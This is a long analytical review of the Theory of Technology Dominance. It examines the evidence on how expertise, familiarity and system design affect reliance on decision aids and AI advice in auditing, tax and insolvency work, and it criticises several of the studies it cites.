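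The effect of rank, which contradicts the theory, is the result least sensitive to how Williams analyzed the data. In the appendix, the estimate is 0.274, still positive and significant, so the odds rise by about 32% per rank. In a third version of the analysis, which the statistical software could not fit properly, the estimate is 0.259 but no longer significant.

### How TTD2 describes the credit-rating study

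Sutton and colleagues cite this dissertation in the TTD2 paper as strong support for every part of the reliance model. Williams analyzed 4,940 credit risk assessments, but they write that he examined over 100,000. The larger number may refer to the 129,614 ratings in the original records or to the 100,619 that Williams excluded.

Williams found that reliance rose with experience instead of falling, and that familiarity and fit had no significant effect in the main analysis. The study did not measure task complexity. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote and suggest that model complexity could stand in for task complexity, because a model that needs more information is probably dealing with a harder problem. If so, proposition 2 predicts that users would accept more ratings from complex models, but Williams found that they accepted fewer. On that interpretation, the study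 contradicts two of the four propositions and supports none.

The dissertation itself may have caused some of the confusion. Its abstract presents the results as further evidence for TTD, but its results chapter describes the finding on experience as inconsistent with the theory.

### Could the theory still be right?

Seniority may be a poor measure of expertise, but this would explain the result only if the errors followed a pattern, for example if the most senior people were the least expert at rating clients. Random errors in measuring experience would normally make its effect look weaker, not reverse it.

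Another possibility is that senior staff accepted more ratings because they had harder clients, but the only available evidence does not support this. From the lowest rank to the highest, the average complexity scores of the models people used were 23.3, 23.6, 27.0, 22.1 and 25.7. Williams describes the scores as rising with rank, but the second-highest rank has the lowest score, and the correlation between rank and model complexity is almost zero (0.006). A client can still be hard to rate for reasons that the number of variables in a model does not capture, such as accounts the user has good reason to doubt.

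TTD2 also predicts that reliance falls only up to moderate experience, after which it can rise again. Williams estimated a single coefficient for all five ranks, which cannot show such a pattern. If the acceptance rates from the lowest rank to the highest were 95%, 90%, 88%, 93% and 97%, for example, a straight line through these invented figures would rise by 0.7 of a percentage point per rank, even though reliance fell over the first three ranks as proposition 1 predicts. A separate estimate for each rank would show whether a similar pattern occurred at the firm.

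The theory would still have to explain why reliance rises among the most senior staff. It attributes high reliance among experts to complex tasks, familiarity with the system and cognitive fit. Senior staff in this sample did not use more complex models than their juniors, and they used the software slightly less often.

Which decisions Williams included may matter more than any of this. Users could bypass the models and rate a client by their own judgement, and they did so in 10,904 of 30,090 ratings. Williams excluded these ratings because no model had made a recommendation, but noted that each could reasonably count as a rejection. If they do, and if users rejected the model's recommendation in 10.4% of the remaining ratings, users declined to rely on the models in about 43% of all ratings.

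Leaving out bypassed ratings could reverse the result for experience if senior staff bypassed the models more often. Suppose a junior and a senior each rate 100 clients. The junior bypasses the models for 10 clients and accepts 81 of the other 90 ratings, while the senior bypasses them for 50 and accepts 47 of the other 50. Williams's method would give the junior an acceptance rate of 90% and the senior one of 94%, even though the junior relied on the software for 81 clients and the senior for only 47. The firm's records include ratings made with and without the models, so they could show whether senior staff bypassed them more often. Without that comparison, the study neither supports nor refutes proposition 1.

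### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have built a larger body of research on *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human advice over an algorithm's, and its opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. Sutton and colleagues place the two on the same scale as non-reliance and reliance, but aversion and appreciation differ in an important way because they involve a comparison with human advice.

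Researchers who study advice often measure its influence as a weight:

*weight of advice = (first judgement − final judgement) / (first judgement − advice)*

The banker in the earlier example, who moved from 12 to 9 after seeing a recommendation of 8, gave it a weight of (12 − 9) / (12 − 8) = 0.75. Algorithm aversion and appreciation depend on the difference between two such weights, one for an algorithm and one for a person who gives the same advice. TTD concerns only the algorithm's weight and how it changes with the user, the task and the system. An auditor who gives software a weight of 0.4 and a colleague 0.6 shows algorithm aversion but still relies considerably on the software. If the firm has replaced the colleague with the software, only the 0.4 affects the audit.

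Sutton and colleagues credit Dietvorst and colleagues with introducing the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. A year later, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the aversion disappeared when people could interact with the algorithm, even if the system limited how much they could contribute. Williams describes a similar result from a 1998 experiment on decision aids by Whitecotton, Butler and Houston. Among its 112 participants, those who chose the information for a decision aid relied on its output more than those who received the information ready-made, even when the ready-made information was better. This earlier result supports the complaint, reported by Sutton and colleagues, that research on algorithm aversion is "old wine in new bottles". TTD's reliance function also leaves out whether people helped to produce the advice, which seems to make them rely on it more.

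In 2019 Logg and colleagues argued that aversion to algorithms is rare. In their seven experiments, people generally preferred algorithmic advice, whether or not the decision was subjective and whatever kind of advice it competed with. More than 85% of the researchers they asked had predicted aversion. Experienced professionals, however, did not show the same preference for algorithmic advice.

Sutton and colleagues consider this exception consistent with proposition 1. But proposition 1 does not apply to highly experienced people, so the theory's conditions for experts explain the exception better. TTD predicts that professionals who use an algorithm for the first time in an experiment will rely little on it, even if it is excellent, because familiarity and congruence are missing. It also predicts that some of them would rely on it after working with it on difficult cases, which a single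 session cannot test.

People can change their minds about an algorithm when they see its results. Sutton and colleagues cite an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which participants predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, with access to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Over repeated trials, participants learned that the algorithm predicted better than they did, and they quickly adopted it. Sutton and colleagues treat this as an effect of familiarity and task complexity. But the participants had learned how the algorithm's track record compared with their own, and TTD's definition of familiarity does not include that knowledge.

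Information about a system's performance does not always increase reliance. In a 2001 experiment by Kaplan, Reneau and Whitecotton, summarized by Williams, 91 people made decisions with the help of a decision aid, and they relied on it more when they did not know how accurate its predictions were. The two findings are compatible if people judge a system by comparing its performance with their own. Someone told only that a program is right 70% of the time may think mainly about the other 30% and may expect to do better alone. Participants in the share-price experiment could also see their own mistakes.

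Experience with a system can therefore improve reliance without increasing it. Kaur's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice* reports two studies suggesting that people with experience of ChatGPT rely on AI more appropriately. Appropriate reliance includes rejecting bad advice, so a familiar user might follow a system less often than a new one. Proposition 3 predicts only that familiarity increases reliance, so in a study that counts accepted recommendations, the familiar user's justified rejections would be evidence against it.

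The theory does not cover some findings about aversion to algorithms. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Jussupow and colleagues, who concluded that people are more willing to accept algorithms that give advice than algorithms that carry out a task themselves. People also think better of an algorithm if humans helped develop it. Sutton and colleagues regard the role of human developers as outside TTD's scope, but it could still matter in an audit firm, where senior staff might trust a program more if they knew that respected colleagues had helped design it.

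### Confidence as a missing factor

How people compare a system's ability with their own depends on their self-confidence, which is different from expertise. Two first-year auditors might each judge inventory controls correctly half the time, while their software is right 70% of the time. If one knows this and the other expects to be right 80% of the time, the first would follow the software and the second would overrule it. TTD predicts equally high reliance from both because they have the same expertise.

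*I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, an experiment in which 529 people played a decision game with an intelligent assistant, considered this possibility. It drew on research in cognitive psychology that found less skilled people may overestimate their ability. The users who most need advice might then be the least willing to take it, which is the reverse of proposition 1. The experimenters measured people's expertise separately from how familiar they said they were with the task. A test of TTD needs to do the same, because a study that asks people to rate their own expertise may measure their confidence instead.

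Overconfidence may affect professionals too. Williams cites a 1997 study of auditors by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke as evidence that users of decision aids generally have more confidence in their own abilities and underestimate what the aid can do. If so, an expert who refuses to rely on a system may not need help with the task, as TTD assumes, or may only believe that they don't. An experimenter could tell which by asking experts to decide some cases alone and estimate how many they got right, before giving them the system for similar cases.

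Triki and Weisner (2014), in *Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance*, reviewed the research on TTD and proposed adding confidence, explanation, initial trust and built trust to the reliance model. Five further propositions connected the new factors to the existing ones. Distinguishing the two kinds of trust would help with cases that familiarity does not cover well. For example, an auditor who has used a program for three years and caught several serious errors it made is very familiar with it, but has probably lost whatever trust they began with.

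TTD2 did not add these factors to the four terms in its reliance function. Leaving them out keeps the theory simple, and some may overlap with factors it already has. Explanations, for example, could work by increasing congruence, and successful use of a system could increase both familiarity and trust. Confidence is harder to explain through the existing factors, since two people with the same expertise, task and software can differ in it. It might explain some of the variation that Williams's measures missed. Before Williams added any explanatory factors, about 64% of the variation in users' tendency to accept a rating was between combinations of user and model, so the same person tended to treat the same model similarly from one client to the next.

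## How novices come to over-rely

Software can mislead a first-year auditor even when its rules are sound. According to Proposition 5, when the user and the system differ in expertise, less expert users are more likely to make bad decisions.

The proposition assumes that a novice may give the system poor inputs and cannot judge whether the resulting advice is reasonable. Each problem makes the other worse, because a strange answer is often the only sign of a wrong input.

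Suppose a first-year auditor visits a company that sells kitchen appliances. One question in the audit firm's software is whether someone independent reviews the stock counts. The warehouse manager says yes, and the junior enters "yes". In fact the reviewer is the manager's assistant, who signs whatever the manager writes down. The software rates the control as effective and recommends light testing. A senior auditor would wonder why a warehouse with effective controls had to write off missing stock after each of its last four counts. The junior has seen the write-offs but does not realize they conflict with the rating.

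Proposition 5 compares novices with more experienced users, so it does not imply that novices decide worse with software than without it. Suppose novices judge 50% of clients correctly alone and 65% with the software, while more experienced auditors judge 75% correctly alone and 80% with it. The software helps the novices more, but they are still more likely to decide poorly, as the proposition predicts. On this reading, the proposition is close to a truism, since people who know less usually make more mistakes with or without software. TTD2 offers an explanation for a more interesting claim, that the software causes errors novices would not otherwise make.

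### The mechanisms that TTD2 adds

TTD2 adds six sub-propositions to explain why novices over-rely. They are easiest to follow as a chain, although TTD2 states only some of the links and the steps may overlap.

The chain starts with memory. Members of an audit team often divide up what they need to remember, so one knows the rules on leases, another knows the client's computer system, and each knows whom to ask. Psychologists call this a transactive memory system, and it works because everyone contributes something. TTD2 predicts that novices will form a one-sided version with an intelligent system, in which they remember where to find information but leave its content to the software. The junior at the appliance company knows that the firm's manual has a page on independent review and could open it in seconds. But they have no reason to, because they would need to know what the page says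 to notice that the assistant's signature is a problem.

TTD2 also predicts that novices will put more mental effort into operating the system than into the decision itself. The junior works hard all afternoon to get through forty screens, fill in fields that stay red until they contain something, and attach documents in the right format, but thinks very little about whether the dishwashers could be stolen.

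TTD2 predicts that as novices put more effort into completing screens, they will become complacent and make two kinds of error, which Mosier and Skitka described in 1999. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The junior makes one by walking past a row of pallets labelled with another company's name and not mentioning them, because no screen covers goods that the client is storing for others. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation without checking it, as the junior does by accepting light testing despite the write-offs. Both errors result from *automation bias*, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search and checking.

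*Automation complacency* is a related idea from research on people who monitor automatic systems. Sutton and colleagues adopt Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) account, in which complacent operators check the system less often than they should and so miss something. The tendency is stronger when operators have other work to do and when the system has performed well for a long time.

Checking less can even be a reasonable choice for a novice. The expected benefit of checking a recommendation is roughly

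*benefit = p × q × L*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* is the chance that this person would notice, and *L* is the cost of leaving the error in place. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and each uncorrected error later costs the firm 40 hours of work. A senior who would notice 80% of errors gains 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 hours by checking. A junior who would notice 10% gains only 0.2 hours. If a check takes half an hour, it is worthwhile for the senior and a waste of time for the junior. TTD2 includes no such calculation, but it suggests that urging juniors to be more vigilant will achieve little unless they also learn what to look for.

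When the junior finishes, the software shows every section of the file as complete, and the junior may conclude that they now know how to assess inventory controls. TTD2 predicts that novices will increasingly misjudge their knowledge and skills in this way. The idea comes from web search experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015). People who looked up explanations online became more confident in their own knowledge, and this confidence spread to related tasks.

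Finally, TTD2 predicts that novices will use *surface knowledge* when they work with intelligent systems. Surface knowledge covers the visible features of a case, such as whether the count sheets have a signature. *Deep knowledge* is an understanding of how the parts of a problem are related. An auditor with deep knowledge understands that a second signature offers protection only if the signer does not depend on the person who counted.

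In the theory, restrictive design, which forces the user through a fixed sequence of steps, contributes to over-reliance in more than one way. According to one sub-proposition, the more a system restricts its users, the more novices will rely on surface knowledge and concentrate on finishing the task. Sutton and colleagues also suggest that a restrictive system seems reliable because it always works the same way, which would encourage complacency. They cite research by Malaescu and Sutton (2015) indicating that novices prefer restrictive systems that lead them through a decision, so a firm that follows its junior staff's preferences may choose the design that requires the least thought from them.

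### Experiments with tax software

Tax software suits a test of proposition 5 because complete beginners and professionals use similar programs for the same task. The major programs also warn users when their figures look inconsistent or aggressive compared with those of the average taxpayer in a similar situation, according to an article on the website Social Science Space. The figures may still be correct, since someone with unusual medical bills may be entitled to an unusual deduction.

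Masselli and colleagues (2002) studied how people respond to prompts about the risk of a tax audit. According to Sutton and colleagues, novices made harmful decisions in response to some of the prompts, while more experienced people considered them without overreacting. A novice might, for instance, give up a lawful deduction to make a warning disappear. This would be a commission error that the novice could not have made on a paper form, which gives no warnings. The result supports the claim that software can create new errors, at least through audit-risk prompts.

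The software as a whole can still be useful to novices. *Do tax decision support systems affect the accuracy of tax compliance decisions?* (Noga and Arnold, 2002) compared people with different amounts of experience. According to *The Role of Confidence in Tax Return Preparation* (Hageman, 2010), the software in that study made both inexperienced and experienced preparers more accurate, although the less experienced often remained less accurate than the others. This result is compatible with Proposition 5, but it contradicts a general claim that novices are better off without the software.

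Hageman then examined the role of confidence. In this experiment, 114 people with differing levels of experience prepared an individual income tax return, either by hand or with a commercial program. Hageman measured their confidence before the task and compared their confidence afterwards with their accuracy. The less experienced people began with less confidence in their ability but were more likely to be overconfident in their result afterwards.

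Among participants who made mistakes, those who used the software were significantly more likely to be overconfident than those who worked by hand. Hageman attributes this to input errors that affected several parts of the return. If someone enters the wrong number of children, for example, the program may do the arithmetic correctly but carry the mistake into every credit and deduction that depends on that number. This finding supports the theory's premise about poor inputs.

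The software users' greater overconfidence does not necessarily mean that the software made them feel surer of themselves. Overconfidence is the difference between believed and actual accuracy, so it also grows when the same mistake makes more of the return wrong. Suppose two people each make one mistake and believe that their return is 95% correct. If the mistake makes 5% of the handwritten return wrong but 20% of the one prepared with software, only the software user is overconfident. The comparison also leaves out everyone who made no mistakes. If the software prevented the simpler mistakes, the software users who still made one may have been unusually weak preparers.

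### Restrictive aids and missed weaknesses

The best evidence on restrictive design comes from a task much like the junior's. In *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, Poh-Sun Seow (2011) gave people one of two computerized aids for assessing a company's internal controls. According to Sutton and colleagues, the more restrictive aid made users state whether each listed control was present or absent, while the other showed a similar list but let users write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the more restrictive aid were worse at identifying problems it hadn't prompted them to consider.

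These are omission errors, though Sutton and colleagues introduce the study as one about commission errors. Both groups had an aid, although elsewhere Sutton and colleagues contrast the users who received more guidance with novices who had to explore on their own, as if one group had worked without help. The experiment therefore shows that one design was harmful compared with another, but it cannot show whether people would have found more weaknesses with no aid at all. It also did not compare novices with experts, so it supports the sub-proposition on restrictive design but not proposition 5 as a whole.

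Seow points out that an aid can rarely prompt every issue a person should consider. A firm choosing between the two designs would need to know how many more of the prompted issues its staff would find with the restrictive one. Suppose a client has 20 control weaknesses, 17 of which are on the software's list. Users of a restrictive aid might find 16 of the 17 and none of the other three, while users of a freer aid might find 12 and two of the other three. Users of the restrictive aid would then find more weaknesses in total, 16 compared with 14. But the weaknesses missing from the list are likely to be the unusual ones, including any that a dishonest manager created to get around the auditors' checklist.

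### What TTD2 borrows from web search and cockpits

The step about one-sided memory rests largely on the "Google effect", which Sparrow and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2011. In one of their experiments, people typed facts into a computer and later remembered fewer if they had expected the computer to save them. The researchers concluded that people tend to remember where to find information instead of the information itself.

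In these experiments, the researchers measured what people remembered and how quickly they reacted to words, but did not scan anyone's brain. The TTD2 paper nevertheless cites them for the claim that the part of the brain used for memory is physically shrinking. It also cites a 2015 article by Loh and Kanai on brain differences in people who grew up with the internet. Even if such differences exist, they would be little evidence of what one audit program does to an adult who starts using it at 23. The theory does not depend on the claim about shrinking, because its sub-propositions about novices are all about what people know, notice and do.

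The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including Sparrow's first experiment, which had suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of computers. They did not find the effect. Their replication did not cover the experiments on memory for saved facts, which are closer to what TTD2 claims. The evidence for inflated confidence after web searches appears stronger. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) cites three separate studies that found it, from 2015, 2021 and 2023.

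The concept of automation bias comes from a different setting than auditing. The usual example of a commission error is a pilot who responds to a cockpit warning without checking the instruments to see whether anything is wrong. The pilot has seconds to act on a signal from a system that runs by itself, whereas an auditor usually has days, can ask a colleague, and has to supply the facts the software works on. These differences could make automation bias weaker in an office, but they could also make it stronger, because a person who has typed in all the facts may feel that they have already done the checking.

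Sutton and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They write that researchers still need to find out whether the effects seen with alarm systems and web search also occur with interactive systems for professional work.

Colombatto and colleagues tested something closer to that work by asking people to plan four events, such as a team-building retreat and an office recruitment event. They offered fixed advice from ChatGPT for each event, but had secretly removed an important step from it to detect omission errors. In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. Those who asked for it or relied on it wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly, and missed key information. A hurried supervisor would probably have preferred their plans to a short one that included the missing step.

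In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The random assignment rules out the explanation that confident people choose to take advice more often. The participants were members of the public planning familiar kinds of events, so the experiment does not show what happens when professionals work in their own field.

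### Whose ability do users overestimate?

TTD2 predicts that novices will come to overestimate their own skill. To correct this, they would need a test without the software. People can also be overconfident because they overestimate the software, in which case they would need to see its mistakes.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) provides data that help distinguish the two. In its first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT-4o, a model from May 2024, at least once for each question. They answered 12.98 questions correctly on average, compared with 9.45 for the 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study by other researchers. The ChatGPT users believed they had got 16.50 right on average.

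The improvement and the overestimate were almost identical, at 3.53 and 3.52 points, although the researchers summarize them as three and four. So participants thought they had gained about twice as much over the earlier group as they really had.

They also estimated several other scores before and after the task:

| Average score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
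| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | Not measured (9.45 in the earlier study) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Most of the participants' overconfidence existed before they answered any questions. Using ChatGPT raised their estimate of their joint score by only about half a point. Their estimate of how well they could do alone on the logic questions hardly changed, while their estimate of ChatGPT's score rose further above the true figure. The estimates for ChatGPT are rough, because they vary so widely that some people must have entered scores above the maximum of 20. Still, participants seem to have been wrong mainly about ChatGPT's ability.

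This is evidence against a strong version of TTD2's prediction, at least for sessions averaging 42 minutes. Colombatto and colleagues did find greater self-confidence, but they asked people how confident they had been "in planning this event". Someone who had just planned it with an AI's help could have been rating themselves and the AI together. Neither study followed people for months, by which time a junior auditor might begin to forget which parts of the work were their own.

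Participants also found it hard to tell which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Fernandes and colleagues' results mean that, given one right and one wrong answer by the same person, choosing the one with higher confidence would identify the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance. An auditor this unsure of where the errors are could not save time by checking only the doubtful answers.

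One likely cause is that people did little of the reasoning themselves. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how this could affect judgement. Struggling with a problem warns a person that they may be getting it wrong, and a quick, fluent answer removes that warning.

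A second study, with 452 people, produced the same pattern. This time Fernandes and colleagues included their own group without AI and paid people for judging their performance accurately. But the size of the overestimate probably depends on the model. ChatGPT-4o answered about a third of the questions wrongly, and current models are much stronger. If a model got 19 out of 20 right, a user who copied every answer without learning any logic and guessed a score of 16.5 would underestimate their performance.

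### Are only novices affected?

Several findings fit the view that inexperience makes people more vulnerable to over-reliance. Novices in the tax experiments overreacted to prompts and were more often overconfident. Arnold, Collier and colleagues' experiment on insolvency decisions also found worse effects among novices. The scoping review found novices especially likely to accept AI answers without verifying them.

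Yet much of the research behind TTD2's account of novices is about experienced workers, such as airline pilots, who still make commission errors after years of training. TTD2 also predicts that experts will become inattentive if a system lets them leave decisions to it.

The reasoning study by Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. The 110 lowest scorers overestimated their results by about 4.5 points and the 22 highest scorers by about 1.7. But everybody guessed a score of around 15 to 18, so low scorers were bound to overestimate by more. When the researchers used a statistical model to separate a general tendency to guess high from a real difference in self-knowledge, the effect disappeared among people who used ChatGPT, though it was present in the earlier group without AI.

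One explanation, from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), is that people can learn little about their own competence from work they do with AI. The quality of unaided work is a fairly good guide to a person's competence, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's because the system supplies part of the competence. Strong and weak workers therefore see similar results.

Participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). Even if they were experts on AI, most were probably novices at the test, since only 13 had taken it before. This result does not contradict TTD2, which defines expertise by the task, but it suggests that a junior who is good with computers is still a novice for the purposes of proposition 5.

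One experiment counts more directly against the idea that novices suffer most. Jean-Lin Seow (2009) compared inexperienced students who had little technical knowledge with highly knowledgeable company directors in *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*. A decision aid improved the students' performance and harmed the directors'. The directors may still have done better than the students overall, which would be consistent with proposition 5 as written. But the result contradicts, at least in this experiment, the stronger claim that aids do the most damage to people who know least. An aid that lists common warning signs of fraud, for instance, could remind a student of signs they would have missed but distract a director from a subtler pattern. TTD2 is mainly about users who know less than their system and barely covers those who know more.

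### Working conditions in audit firms

Dowling and Leech studied a more realistic situation than laboratory experiments, where participants usually have no manager and can take as long as they like, in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit process* (2014). One of the four largest accounting firms had introduced a restrictive system to support its audits. Such systems give staff quick access to standards, firm policies, templates and guidance, and often control the order of their work. According to Sutton and colleagues, junior auditors at the firm felt they were better auditors than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily. More experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could do the work without the system.

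Sutton and colleagues treat this as an example of miscalibrated confidence. It may be, but the juniors could have been right that they produced better audits with the system than earlier juniors had without it. They would be miscalibrated only if they also believed they could do as well alone, and their seniors' doubts are opinions rather than measurements. In a 2020 study by Stensjö, junior auditors admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. They were not overconfident, and they used the tools anyway. A junior with a deadline and a screen they have to complete may follow the software without overestimating it, so correcting people's confidence will not always correct their behaviour.

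Time pressure makes several steps in the chain more likely. Sutton and colleagues cite research suggesting that multitasking and pressure to perform lead to shallower decisions. Firms also buy these systems partly to save time. If a firm cuts an inventory audit from twenty hours to twelve because the software handles the paperwork, a junior may lose the hours in which they might have wondered about the assistant's signature.

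Review by a senior should catch such mistakes, but the senior works from the same completed file as the software. If AI makes a novice's work resemble an expert's, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues, the reviewer loses a clue about who needs closer supervision. A junior whose file comes back without comments then has more reason to believe the work is sound.

Managers in audit firms know about these risks. For *AI Use in Auditing*, published in 2025, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed seven audit partners, four auditors or audit managers, two technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional organization. The interviewees described four main precautions. Their firms limited AI tools to narrow, mostly routine tasks, generally did not make them compulsory, chose tools whose workings auditors could see, and trained junior staff in the technology.

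TTD2 gives reasons to doubt each of these precautions, though they are sensible. Audit managers who did not use a tool had to explain why, so its use was less voluntary than it sounds. One partner referred to a "mandate" and justified it by the gain in quality. Training in technology does not teach a junior to recognize a weak control, and the small correlation in the reasoning study suggests that technical knowledge can go with more overconfidence. Some interviewees still saw little danger of lost competence, because their young staff were good with technology and learning new technical skills.

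The same partner described a plan for testing operating expenses and equipment purchases in which AI would make a first pass through large volumes of documents and an auditor would review the results. This would free auditors from tedious work. It would also have them monitor an automatic system that is usually right while they have other tasks to do, and researchers have found complacency under these conditions.

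Seethamraju and Hecimovic say the interviewees' view may be optimistic and call for evidence from more kinds of people. Half of the interviewees were partners, and the group averaged 12 years of audit experience, so the study is better evidence of what firms intend than of what first-year staff do. Several interviewees worried that juniors would lose interest in routine tasks and become careless. Another partner saw a deeper problem in that auditors can review the tools' results because they once did the same work by hand, but firms are now giving that work to the tools.

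## How experts work with a system

Proposition 6 predicts that when a user's expertise matches the system's, more reliance leads to better decisions. Auditors who once tested controls by hand, for example, can judge whether a program's advice makes sense.

Suppose the audit firm sends a senior to the appliance company instead of the junior. The senior also hears that someone independent reviews the stock counts, but asks who and learns that it is the warehouse manager's assistant. Once the senior enters this, the software rates the control as weak. It also flags that the assistant can approve returned goods, a detail from the client's computer records that the senior had not seen. The final assessment is better than either the senior or the software would have produced alone.

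### The premises behind proposition 6

Proposition 6 covers only expertise and reliance, but the example also depended on other factors. The senior stayed engaged and asked a question that the software did not require. The software could accept the correction and revise its rating. The senior and the software each had information the other lacked.

Sutton and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert engages and collaborates with the system. They cite Hale and Kasper (1989), who found negative effects when either the computer or the human dominated the decision. They are less explicit that the expert and the system need different knowledge. They say the two can form an effective transactive memory system if the user brings "equivalent knowledge" to it. But such a system divides knowledge between partners, which is useful only if they know different things. Software that contains exactly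 what the expert knows can save time but cannot correct the expert's mistakes.

A short calculation shows how these premises work together. If an expert and a system are equally accurate, the cases that only the expert gets right are exactly as common as the cases that only the system gets right. The expert's gain in accuracy from seeing the system's advice is then

*gain = d × (g − b)*

where *d* is the share of cases that only the system gets right, *g* is how often the expert accepts the system's answer in those cases, and *b* is how often the expert gives up a correct answer for the system's wrong one.

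Suppose a senior and the software each assess 100 clients and each get 80 right, including 12 that the other gets wrong. If the senior accepts 9 of the software's 12 good corrections and 3 of its 12 bad ones, the final score is 80 + 9 − 3 = 86. A senior who always follows the software scores 80, as does one who always ignores it. The benefit comes from accepting the right advice and disappears with complete reliance, so proposition 6 cannot hold for every degree of reliance.

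The calculation is also in tension with proposition 4, because a congruent system tends to make the same mistakes as its user, which makes *d* small. A firm might avoid this by giving the system information that people rarely see, such as the time of every delivery to every warehouse, while keeping its reasoning recognizable to its user.

### Collaborative design

TTD2 predicts that a more collaborative design makes experts engage with a system and rely on it more, and that this reliance improves their decisions. In a collaborative design, the user and the system both contribute to each decision, as Arnold and Sutton imagined for the electronic colleague.

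A system can demand a lot of activity from experts without being collaborative. Sutton and colleagues (2018) recount an example that Dowling and Leech found at a large accounting firm. Experienced reviewers wanted to concentrate on the high-risk parts of an audit, but the system would not let them continue until they had signed off every minor document. It required their involvement at every step but made no use of their knowledge of where the risks were.

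More engagement may also fail to improve decisions. As in Whitecotton, Butler and Houston's experiment, taking part can make people rely more on an aid even when their own choice of information is worse. Similarly, a senior who has spent an hour answering a program's questions may feel that the conclusion is partly their own and be less willing to reject it. Researchers therefore need to test TTD2's predictions about engagement and decision quality separately.

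### The insolvency experiments

The most direct evidence for proposition 6 comes from insolvency work, in which accountants decide, for example, whether a company in financial trouble should keep trading. In *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery*, Collier, Leech and Clark (1999) describe INSOLVE, a program they built to understand how specialists make such decisions. They tested it with 17 experts and found it accurate. Arnold and Sutton worked with this group on a series of experiments on what happens when other people use an intelligent system for the same work.

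The researchers first looked at a weakness in unaided judgement. People who receive evidence piece by piece often give too much weight to whatever came last, which psychologists call recency bias. The belief-adjustment model describes how this happens. In a simplified version, each new piece of evidence changes a person's belief as follows:

*new belief = old belief + w × (evidence − old belief)*

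Here *w* is the weight the person gives to new evidence. Suppose a practitioner begins by giving a company a 50% chance of recovery and uses a weight of 0.5. A full order book suggests a chance of 80%, and a bank's refusal to extend a loan suggests 20%. If the practitioner hears about the orders first, the estimate rises to 65% and then falls to 42.5%. If the practitioner hears about the refusal first, the estimate falls to 35% and then rises to 57.5%. The same evidence leads to estimates that differ by 15 percentage points and fall on opposite sides of 50%.

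Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000), in *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, tested 87 experienced insolvency practitioners for recency bias, the tendency to overreact to newly acquired evidence. They found that greater experience did not reduce it. In 2004, Arnold and colleagues examined how an intelligent decision aid affects this bias. They compared experts (partners, directors and managers) with less experienced practitioners. The aid made the bias worse among the novices and reduced it among the experts.

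Together, the two studies suggest that the aid reduced a bias that experts still had after years of practice. One possible explanation is that experts compared the aid's advice with everything they already knew about the company, while novices treated the advice as one more piece of news and overreacted to it, as they did to other news.

However, a less biased decision is not necessarily a better one. A practitioner shows no recency bias if they give a company a 50% chance of recovery regardless of the order in which they see the evidence, but the estimate may still be wrong. The 2004 experiment also compared users with different expertise rather than aids with different designs, so it supports proposition 6 but does not show that collaborative design caused the benefit.

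It is also unclear whether the theory came before the test. The University of Melbourne's *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research*, a list of the group's work, includes a February 1998 talk with "A Partial Test of the Theory of Technology Dominance" in its title. Arnold and Sutton published the theory that same year. If the talk reported early results from this line of experiments, those results may have influenced the theory, which would make their agreement with it less impressive.

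### When explanations help

TTD2 also predicts that experts collaborate better with a system when they can see how it uses information to reach its recommendations. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) studied this in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, using an improved version of the insolvency system. It offered feedforward explanations while users entered facts, describing how the system would combine them, and feedback explanations after the recommendation, giving the logic behind it. For example, a feedforward explanation might explain why it matters which assets a bank can seize, while a feedback explanation might explain why the system recommends closing the company.

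Novices used feedforward explanations more than experts did, and experts mainly used feedback explanations. This makes sense because a novice may not understand why the system needs a fact, while an expert already knows why but wants to check the conclusion. Sutton and colleagues (2018) concluded that designers should match the type of explanation to the user's expertise and provide it automatically, without interrupting the work.

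Experts relied on the system more when it gave explanations. Sutton and colleagues count this as support for transparency, but experts can rely on a system more without working with it better. Suppose explanations raise a senior's acceptance of good corrections from 75% to 85%, and of bad ones from 25% to 35%. The senior now relies on the system more, but the difference between the two rates is still 50 percentage points, so the senior's decisions are no more accurate than before. To show that transparency improves decisions, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and count how often experts reject them.

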